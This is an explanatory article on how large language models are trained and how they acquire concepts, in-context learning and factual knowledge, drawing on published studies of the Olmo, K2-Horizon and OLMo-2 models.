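# How large language models learn from raw text and feedback, and how far their data must be curated

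## How a language model is trained, stage by stage

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Repeatedly choosing a likely continuation, adding it to the text and running the program again can produce essays, computer code and answers to questions. ChatGPT and Claude are products of this kind. The model's probabilities come from training rather than from rules written by people. A developer sets up an enormous formula with adjustable numbers that start at random values, and an automatic procedure changes them until the formula predicts real text well. Most training uses huge quantities of text, largely from the web. A shorter part at the end uses example answers, people's preferences and automatic checks to shape how the model responds to a user.

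Few developers publish the text they train on or the decisions behind it. Most of the figures here come from two exceptions. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models with all their data and code, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) does the same for six newer models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

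### One prediction, worked through

Before a model can use a text, a small program cuts it into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each one has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The program usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rare one into several tokens. In the English web text used to train Olmo 3, a token averages about four and a half characters. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

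The adjustable numbers in the formula are the model's parameters. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion, but uses only about 23 billion to process each token.

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at noon", and the model, early in its training, has the first seven words as input. It spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary: 0.30 on "the", say, a good deal on "a" and on various numerals, and 0.02 on "noon". The right answer is "noon", so the model has done badly. The loss puts a figure on how badly. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

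loss = −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9

The loss would be zero if the model had given "noon" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero. A loss of 3.9 is what a model would get if it gave fifty candidates equal probability.

Now the parameters have to change. For each one, calculus gives a slope: how much the loss would rise or fall if that number went up by a hair. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the entire list in one backward sweep through the formula. The training program then moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

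new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The effect of a step is easy to see near the model's output, where the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score before turning the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the right one. The slope is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98 for "noon" and 0.30 for "the". Stepping against the slopes therefore pushes the score of "noon" up sharply and pushes each other score down in proportion to its token's probability. If the score of "noon" ends up about 0.95 higher relative to the rest, its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and the loss falls from 3.9 to about 3.0, the same loss as choosing evenly among twenty tokens.

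A jump of that size from one update is generous. In practice a single update averages the slopes over a large batch of text, so that no one sentence counts for much. For its largest model, the K2 Team used batches of 33.6 million tokens and a learning rate of at most 0.00014, and made 450,000 updates. (It also used a refinement of the simple rule above, called AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step according to that parameter's recent slopes.)

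A model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4. Over the last thousand updates of pretraining, the K2-Horizon flagship's loss averaged 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 0.38 on the right token. The loss did not fall steadily. At one point it jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run got past that stretch only after engineers restarted it from a considerably earlier saved copy of the model.

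The loss depends on the text as well as on the model. When the K2 Team changed the mix of training text about halfway through training, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and never returned to its old level, because the model was now predicting different text. The loss also doesn't track every ability. One of the smaller K2-Horizon models lost about 28 percentage points on a broad exam-style test at one checkpoint and had recovered them by the next, with no corresponding jump in the loss.

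### Why raw text needs no labels, and what "raw" means

Teaching a program to recognise cats in photographs traditionally meant paying people to mark which photographs had cats in them. Raw text needs no such marking, because the model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and the text already contains the answer. Researchers call this self-supervision. The K2 Team describes a document as a dataset in which each token "is a label for the context before it". A stretch of 8,192 tokens, the length that both teams used in pretraining, yields 8,191 labelled examples.

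Because each token serves as a label, a page stating that 2 + 2 = 5 contains one wrong label, and the tokens around it are still good ones. The K2 Team uses this argument to justify training on millions of model-written mathematics solutions without checking them against reference answers. The argument seems right for scattered errors, but it doesn't cover a falsehood that thousands of pages repeat in the same words, because the wrong label then appears consistently and no conflicting labels average it out.

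So the text can be unstructured prose, code and forum chatter, without the fixed fields of a table or a person's judgment attached to each item. It still needs processing before training, however. The main source of web text for open models is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that its operators release in successive dumps. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of these dumps, reaching to the end of 2024. The archive stores pages as servers deliver them, including the HTML code that browsers use to lay out each page, so a program had to extract the readable text before anyone could train on it.

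An extraction program that suits news articles can mangle equations, which is why Olmo 3's training data also includes FineMath, a set of mathematical pages from Common Crawl reprocessed to keep the notation intact. After extraction, the Olmo team filtered the collection and removed duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

Data curation here means all the deliberate choices about training text: how to extract it, what to drop, which duplicates to remove, how to mix the sources, and whether to have a model rewrite some of it or produce more. By that definition, every corpus is curated to some degree, and the disagreement is over how far to go.

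General web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1 per cent of the tokens in the resulting mix for Olmo 3. Academic PDFs account for 13.6 per cent and code for 6.9 per cent, and most of the rest comes from FineMath. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for only 0.04 per cent.

Developers who don't crawl the web themselves still draw largely on Common Crawl and a few other public archives. Marin, a project that trains models in public, assembled 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 existing datasets. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that most of the volume came from a handful of organisations, whose collections derive from those archives, and that many of the available datasets are largely duplicates of one another.

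### Pretraining, mid-training, post-training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's parameters. Olmo 3 is the example here because token counts exist for all of its stages. Ettinger and colleagues give the counts for the stages that produce the base model, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens. The table also includes the K2-Horizon flagship for scale.

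| Stage | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion, then 50 billion for longer inputs | about 1.9 trillion |
| Post-training | 45 billion | 330 billion of example answers, plus reinforcement learning |

Pretraining is next-token prediction on general text, as in the ferry example. The smaller Olmo 3 model made one full pass, or epoch, over its mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Held gives a higher range, 15 to 40 trillion tokens, for recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Pretraining also accounts for most of the cost. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, everything up to and including mid-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, while post-training took about nine days. Ettinger and colleagues estimate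 that the whole run cost $2.75 million, excluding the research that led up to it.

After pretraining, a model has wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. When given a question, it may answer or write more questions, because some web pages list one question after another.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the text. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on another open model, defines it as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Olmo 3's mid-training uses 100 billion tokens. Some come from high-scoring web pages and academic papers, but well over half are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them. The synthetic text includes worked mathematics problems, code, questions with answers, and samples of step-by-step reasoning. Developers generally also include some of the kind of text used in pre-training, so that the model does not lose its general abilities.

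The stage has a large effect for its size. It adds less than two per cent to the tokens that the smaller Olmo 3 model had already been trained on, but during the stage the model's average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on a set of mathematics tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding tests. Its average on reading and general-knowledge tests rose less, from 68.5 to 71.3.

The mathematics figure should be discounted somewhat, because some of the new text consisted of problems that the team had modelled on the training questions of MATH, one of the benchmarks in that average. The model had therefore practised on problems similar to the test questions, although the team did search the mid-training text for actual test questions and remove them. Smaller controlled runs also suggest that the choice of text affects performance. In one comparison on equal token budgets, a mix with reasoning samples scored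 26.8 on a test of school arithmetic problems, while web text alone scored 18.4. The same mix scored a point and a half lower than web text alone on a broad knowledge test.

The last part of mid-training teaches the model to handle longer inputs. It raised Olmo 3's input limit from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, and the K2 Team raised its flagship model's limit to about half a million.

Post-training turns this base model into one that a person can talk to. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example conversations. The training program uses the same loss as before but counts only the tokens in the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write answers and isn't trained to write users' questions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a small case of this, with 200,000 conversations about general topics, science and software repair.

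After that, the model no longer has a fixed answer to copy. It learns from judgements about which of two answers is better, or it writes its own attempts and a program checks whether they are correct. The Olmo team used fine-tuning on examples and then these two methods in turn to train the version of its model that reasons at length before it answers. Tokens are an awkward unit for the last method, reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating and scoring attempts. The K2 Team reports 4.7 days of reinforcement learning and 8.6 days of fine-tuning on examples.

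The training stages now overlap. Both teams put instructions and reasoning samples into mid-training, and nearly 17 per cent of the K2 Team's pretraining corpus consists of worked problems with the reasoning written out. A "base model" of 2026 may therefore have been trained on many model-written answers before post-training begins, which makes it harder to establish where an ability came from.

### Two disputes

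Researchers disagree about how carefully the text must be curated. Some select the best pages and discard the rest. Others have models rewrite pages or generate new text, as the K2 Team did for about 10 trillion tokens. Still others would leave most of the web as it is, because they think a large model can get some use even out of poor pages. Held sorts his documents by quality but calls the weaker ones "still useful", because much of the text a model handles in use will be messy too. Researchers also disagree about whether feedback teaches a model anything or only brings out what it learned in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues describe it both ways. They want a base model whose abilities post-training can easily elicit, but they also credit training on preferences with expanding what the model can reason about beyond what training on example answers had achieved. Post-training accounts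 for less than one per cent of Olmo 3's tokens, which makes it plausible that it only brings out existing abilities. But the mathematics scores more than doubled during mid-training, which was also small.

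## How predicting the next word yields concepts and skills

During training, a model's parameters change only to make the next token more probable, so any grasp it has of meaning must come from patterns in how words are used. Linguists have long argued that such patterns carry a good deal of meaning. The distributional hypothesis, which J. R. Firth popularised in the 1950s, holds that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, "ferry" and "boat" both appear near "harbour" and "passengers", so someone who knew neither word could work out from enough sentences that they are related in meaning.

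Training to predict the next word rewards a model for representing words that are used in similar ways by similar numbers. If it represents "ferry" and "boat" this way, every sentence about boats also improves its predictions about ferries, so its loss falls faster than if it learned separately what tends to follow each word.

### Words as lists of numbers

The simplest demonstration is word2vec, a program from Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, gave every word a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers, and adjusted the vectors until each word's vector was good at predicting the words around it. In the version called skip-gram, the probability that word *o* appears near word *w* is

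p(o | w) = exp(u_o · v_w) / Σ_x exp(u_x · v_w)

Here v_w is the vector of the input word, and u_o is the vector of the neighbouring word. Each word has a separate vector for each role. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary. Training raises the average logarithm of this probability, which amounts to lowering the loss from the previous section with nearby words as the targets instead of only the next one. Since the formula represents the input word only by v_w, two words with the same neighbours end up with nearly the same vector.

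The vectors also captured relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) found that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris", although the training included no explicit information about what a capital is. The paper also explains why adding vectors works. A word's vector determines the logarithms of its neighbours' probabilities, and adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum of two vectors gives high probability to neighbours that are likely for both words. For example, "Russian" plus "river" is near "Volga River".

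These examples look tidier than the average result. On a test of about 19,500 analogies, skip-gram vectors trained on 320 million words correctly answered 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar. The test was strict in counting synonyms as wrong, but it made the task easier by excluding the words in the question from the possible answers. More training text raised accuracy on analogies between phrases from 66 per cent with 6 billion words to 72 per cent with 33 billion.

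### A concept that nobody labelled

A word2vec vector describes a word in isolation, but prediction can also teach a network to represent properties of a whole passage, such as whether a reviewer liked a product. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The network kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, or units, one of which turned out to track whether the review was favourable.

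Such a unit would lower the loss because a review's tone helps predict its words. Suppose "not" follows "I would" 20% of the time in reviews generally, but 60% of the time in hostile ones. A network that detects the hostility can give "not" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, which cuts its loss on that word from 1.6 to 0.5.

The team sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy by setting a single threshold on this unit. Using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy only to 92.9 per cent, so this one unit held nearly everything the network had retained about sentiment. The team needed labelled reviews to find the unit and set the threshold, but the network had learned the distinction without them. The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the team held it at a positive value, the network produced mostly favourable reviews, and when they held it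 at a negative value, it produced complaints with an occasional cheerful sentence.

The choice of text limited what the network learned. It did poorly at judging the similarity of sentences that describe pictures, such as one about a sea turtle hunting for fish, because its training text was only about products.

### Concepts inside current models

Current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's vector using the tokens before it, so the vector for "May" can contain different numbers in a date and in a request for permission. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some property of the text.

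A feature is often a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) finds a direction by averaging the activations at one layer over prompts that have a concept, then subtracting the average over prompts that lack it. The paper then adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is known as steering.

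Some concepts take up more than one direction. In language models the twelve months lie on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a plain fact about text: how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They work with the quantity

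log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

which compares how often words *i* and *j* occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Word vectors of the word2vec kind approximately reproduce the strongest patterns in the table of these values for all pairs of words. If the values depend only on distance around a cycle, the patterns must be waves, and the two slowest waves give month number *m* the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), up to a constant. Those are twelve points on a circle. The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years and something close to a map for American states, and the team found both in word vectors and in large language models.

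They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The circle came back with the months in the right order, because many other words vary with the season: "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. Numbers such as "one" and "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the circle. So the model doesn't need sentences that directly relate the months to one another, and the concept is spread over a large part of the vocabulary. The proofs cover only word vectors. The evidence for large language models is that the predicted shapes appear in them.

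*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) similarly argues that, in next-token training itself, concepts emerge as the main axes of variation in the training statistics. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the symmetry argument to other families of concepts. It predicts that major and minor chords will form the circle of fifths, the arrangement of keys that music students learn.

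A model may not use a concept that researchers can read from its activations. To test whether it does, they can change the activations and see whether the predictions change, as Radford and his colleagues did with their sentiment unit. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) did this systematically on seven models at several points in training. They split a layer's activations into components, rebuilt the activations from only some of them, and ran the rest of the model. They had to keep 73 per cent of the components in the median model to reproduce the activations, but 6.6 per cent was enough to preserve the predictions, with a loss of 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Activations rebuilt from that small set were hardly closer to the originals than a plain average would have been, so most of what a layer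 represents had little effect on the predictions tested. However, the components come from a mathematical decomposition and may not match any concept a person could name.

### Learning from the prompt

A trained model can also learn something new from its input while its parameters stay fixed. For example, it can use invented words correctly after seeing a few of them with their translations. This is called in-context learning, and nobody designed the training objective to produce it.

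Part of the mechanism is well understood. Transformers contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two steps that such heads learn. If a story mentions "Tovik Brandal" and "Tovik" appears again some pages later, a head in one layer has already marked "Brandal" with the information that "Tovik" came before it. At the second "Tovik", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds that mark and raises the probability of "Brandal". The induction head works even for names that never occurred in training, because it depends only on the repetition.

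Induction heads form quite suddenly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the heads form. Afterwards the model predicts repeated sequences better, but does worse where a repeated word is followed by a different word than before. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that the accuracy of a small model trained to label items from examples stayed at about 50 per cent, as if the model were guessing between the two labels in its input, and then jumped to 99.99 per cent as the heads formed. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the correct labels were coming from the second layer.

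Whether in-context learning appears depends on the training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. In some sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times. This imitates the burstiness of ordinary text, where a rare name that occurs once in an article is likely to occur again soon. To test in-context learning, they used characters absent from training and assigned the labels at random.

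More bursty sequences produced more in-context learning. It also increased when the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, and when a character could have different labels in different sequences, much as a word can have several senses. But models that learned from context mostly failed to store the fixed labels in their parameters. They did both only when a few classes were common and most were rare, in about the proportions of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design, failed to learn from context on the same data. The experiment used images, so it applies to text only by analogy, though the analogy is close. It suggests that the clustered and rare words in ordinary writing are useful to a model, and that a curator who evened out their distribution could do harm.

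### One skill, followed through training

When asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a language model can compare their areas, name the country that appeared more often in its training text, or always name the first one. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, worked out which of these a model does at each point in training. They asked the model about every pair of countries in both orders and fitted a statistical model to its choices, with three predictors: how often each country had occurred in the training text so far, its position in the question, and the true ratio of the areas. A predictor matters to the extent that dropping it makes the choices harder to predict.

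Early in training, the model favoured the country that was mentioned more often, which is a fair guess because large countries tend to get more mentions. It then relied on position, and only later on area.

The team trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch so it could vary the data. Models this size never learned to compare areas from natural text alone. Adding correct comparison sentences amounting to 0.01 per cent of the tokens was not enough either, and the model kept relying on position. At 0.1 per cent, about a million tokens in each pass over the data, all three phases appeared. At 1 per cent, the model went straight from relying on frequency to answering correctly. When the team withheld a fifth of the country pairs from training, the model's answers on those pairs followed the true areas about as closely as on the rest, so it had not simply memorised the pairs.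 It may still have learned a ranking of countries rather than their areas, because a ranking is enough to answer every question.

In a second experiment the team selected text so that every country had roughly equal mentions. The frequency phase weakened, and correct comparison emerged sooner. The team concludes that flattening the distribution could make training more efficient. This seems to conflict with the 2022 experiment, where evenly spread classes kept models from storing labels at all. The results may differ because each country still had about 10,000 mentions, whereas the characters were many and rare. The team acknowledges that the selection also changed what the text was about.

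To check this at larger scale, they used OLMo-2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which had only natural text for this task. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| OLMo-2 model | Starts comparing areas correctly | Accuracy at the end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | never | 61% |
| 7 billion | never | 65% |
| 13 billion | after about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
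| 32 billion | after about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

The team also tested the 32-billion model on eight other comparisons, such as people's birth years and universities' endowments, asking for both the larger and the smaller item. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the main influence in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, for which the better-known name is usually the wrong answer. The phases mostly came in the same order, although some tasks skipped one. Nobody varied OLMo-2's training data, so the results for the larger models show the same pattern but don't prove what caused it.

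### Where reasoning comes from

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues studied trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from question to question and often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to matter across many problems of one type. Those documents seldom contained the answer but often showed a method, in formulae or code. The search covered 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training text, so it may have missed documents that stated the answers.

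Training on purely procedural data can also help with language. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model of 254 million parameters on steps of formal logic, then discarded the parts tied to the logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The model reached 80 per cent on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer text tokens than a model trained without the logic, and finished at 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the other model. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because they kept only tasks on which at least one model with such preliminary training had reached 80 per cent. Loss on ordinary text barely differed between the two models.

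### Surface correlations or meaning?

Sceptics object that models learn only correlations between words. A model trained on text has never seen a ferry or felt the cold in December, and they argue that its fluency hides its failure to understand what the words refer to.

The entity-comparison results support the objection. At the end of pretraining, two of the four OLMo-2 models relied on a shortcut unrelated to size. Even the small models that learned to compare areas were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name. Induction heads also support the objection, since they copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, whether or not it makes sense.

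But "surface" is a poor description of some structures that models learn from word statistics. These structures correspond to something beyond particular word sequences, and models use them. The circle of months remains even when every direct link between months is removed, and Karkada and colleagues cite work showing that models use such circles to calculate, for example, which month comes five after November. The sentiment unit controlled the tone of what the network wrote. The small comparison model correctly compared pairs that its training text had never compared.

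None of this shows that a model understands December as a person does, and experiments on activations probably can't settle that question. They can show whether a particular model still relies on a particular shortcut. In the entity-comparison study, that depended on the model's size and on whether relevant text made up a large enough share of the training data. The threshold was somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, so a filter that removed a small amount of relevant text could leave a model relying on the shortcut.

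## How a model learns, stores and forgets facts

A model can compare the areas of France and Brazil only if its parameters store some information about those areas. It acquires that information through the small updates described earlier, each of which makes one batch of text slightly more probable. Researchers can track how a model learns a single fact by inventing one, so that they know the model has not already learned it, and adding it to the training text.

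### One fact's progress through training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, learns new facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars under its prime minister, Zorgon. They then resumed pretraining from saved copies of the model and added the passages to its batches, which held about four million tokens each. A third of the passages went in once. The rest went in ten times, a hundred updates apart, either word for word or reworded each time. After every update, the team measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its statements.

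Each exposure raised the probability of the right ending within a few updates. The probability then fell, but the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, so the gains accumulated. The gains were largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined statements. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. But a copy already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. On this evidence, long training gives a model more exposures to more facts but doesn't make it learn them faster.

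The forgetting followed a regular curve. If R is the share of the gain that remains *t* updates after its peak, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For passages repeated word for word, *a* was about 0.25 in a model partway through pretraining, so the model loses about a quarter of the original gain with every tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure. It loses as much between the 10th and 100th updates as between the 100th and the 1,000th. (The paper calls this a power law, though the formula is logarithmic.) If this trend continues, the gain reaches zero after roughly 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. That is a long extrapolation, because the team followed the model for only about 1,500 updates after the last exposure.

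Chang and colleagues infer that if the interval between mentions of a fact exceeds the time the model takes to forget it, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. For example, a fact mentioned once per 100 billion tokens would appear about 59 times in the smaller Olmo 3 model's 5.93 trillion training tokens. The threshold must vary from fact to fact, since related facts can help and conflicting ones can interfere. Nobody has tested it directly.

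Repeating text exactly produced bigger gains at first than rewording it, but the model usually lost those gains faster, and the two methods ended up about level. The decay rate was higher for exact repeats in seven of nine comparisons, equal in one and lower in one. The team suggests that this is one reason removing repeated documents (deduplication) improves models.

Batch size also mattered. Cutting the batch to a sixteenth of its size moved the point at which the gain would vanish from about 100 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Much of that difference arises because a smaller batch uses fewer tokens per update, but the gain would also vanish after fewer updates, about 11,000 instead of about 25,000. A fact therefore has to recur more often in the text if the batches are small.

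### The plateau before recall

Chang and colleagues started from models that had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens. A model that starts from random parameters seems to learn nothing from its first exposures to a fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. To distinguish knowledge of the facts from recitation of the text, they tested the models on wordings held back from training for each person.

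The models first learned how common each answer is overall, for example how many people come from Shanghai. This lowered the loss as far as possible without knowledge of any individual. The loss then stayed at that level for a period almost proportional to the number of people in the data, and fell again as the models learned where each person came from.

The model's attention changes during the plateau. To learn that James Zhu comes from Shanghai, the model has to connect "Shanghai" with his name, but at first its attention heads draw mostly on the words around the answer, such as "is a native of". Corrections flow back along the same connections, so when the model predicts the wrong city, the correction spreads over irrelevant words and little of it reaches the name.

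The team tested this explanation by training new models that were forced to use attention patterns copied from another model. With patterns from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model because they concentrated on the wrong words.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data more often than others. The model can develop the recall mechanism on the frequently mentioned people and then use it for everyone else, but it learns the rarely mentioned people slowly. When there were many people, the team got better results by training on a subset first and then on everyone. An uneven distribution also helped in the handwritten-character experiments in the previous section, though the skill there was learning from the prompt.

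### Where the facts are

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. In a simple form, the feed-forward part computes

output = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where *x* is the token's vector, each kᵢ and vᵢ is a learned vector, and *f* turns negative numbers into roughly zero. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this as a lookup table. When *x* resembles a key kᵢ, the layer adds the matching value vᵢ to the token's vector.

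According to earlier research that Zucchet and colleagues summarise, a model recalls a fact in three steps. First, an early attention layer gathers the parts of a person's name onto its last token. Feed-forward layers then use the assembled name as a key and add what the model has stored about that person. Finally, a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

Meng and colleagues (2022) tested this account in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They scrambled the subject's name inside the model, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring those of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name, had a large effect. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the key for the Eiffel Tower returned a value for Rome. The edited model placed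 the tower in Rome even when the prompt used different words.

The edit shows that changing these weights is enough to change the answer. It doesn't rule out storage elsewhere, and there is good evidence that models can store facts in other weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with no feed-forward layers. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models had stored about as much per parameter as ordinary ones. After 100 exposures, they had stored less, by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers may be where models store facts most quickly.

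Storing facts under a name also helps explain the reversal curse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when given B and asked for A. Across many celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Training on a sentence that begins with Cruise attaches his mother's name to his, but not the reverse. Text that also states the fact the other way round supplies the missing association, and Allen-Zhu and Li cite findings that rewriting training text this way helps.

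### Why one wording may not be enough

A model can also store a fact in a way that prevents any question from retrieving it. An earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) shows this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. A typical biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Each of the six sentences uses one of about fifty templates. In the basic version, each person has one biography, and the sentences are always in the same order.

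The pair pretrained a small model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. Fine-tuning taught it what a question looks like and how to reply. They then tested whether it could answer the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023), a companion paper, reports an average accuracy of 9.7 per cent when each person's biography appeared in only one wording. With five differently worded biographies per person, and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96.6 per cent. A larger model, longer pretraining or different fine-tuning settings did not make up for having only one wording.

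This happens because the model learns to predict each fact from the text before it. If Anya's employer always comes after the same four sentences, the model can learn to predict "Meta Platforms" from all of that text. It can then recite the biography perfectly but may fail to answer a question about her employer, because the question contains only her name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the one clue that always comes before the answer, so the model attaches the facts to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training simple classifiers on the model's activations. The classifiers could read a person's attributes almost entirely from the vectors at the name when the biographies were varied, but not when each person had only one biography.

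*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in newer models. A model with 160 million parameters predicted the start of an answer correctly about 95 per cent of the time on the biographies it had trained on, whether each person had one biography or five. On new wordings, accuracy was 95 per cent with five biographies and 15 per cent with one. Models trained on varied text also attended more to the names.

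Two further results are more encouraging for people who rarely appear in training text. When only some of the invented people had many biographies, accuracy improved for the others as well, so text about celebrities can teach a model how to store facts about everyone else. And when pretraining included the questions about half of the people from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person.

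It's less clear how much rewording matters in a large model, since Chang and colleagues found that exact and reworded passages worked about equally well. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between this result and Allen-Zhu and Li's to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short sequences, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048 longer ones. In Lee's tests with batches of 64, repeating a document helped for about 20 exposures before the model overfitted and got worse, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. With batches of 256 there was little difference, probably because the other text in a large batch also prevents overfitting.

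That is plausible, but batch size can't be the only difference. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies, so the models couldn't learn from other text how to attach facts to names. They also tested the models with questions, whereas Chang and colleagues measured the probability of sentence endings.

Lee and colleagues then tried a stronger kind of variety. They took 36 recent documents (computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports) and had a model rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers, which they call auxiliary views. They then trained OLMo-2 models, keeping the number of tokens about each document equal across conditions. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model in the run closest to real pretraining, with batches of 1,024.

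| Text added to training | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The document, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The document and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The same, plus auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing added almost nothing here, but the auxiliary views helped even with facts the original document states outright. However, the model trained only on auxiliary views was worse than the others at completing sentences with the document's exact phrases. The gains on factual questions were modest, about five percentage points over plain repetition, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, hardly benefited.

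### How much a model can hold

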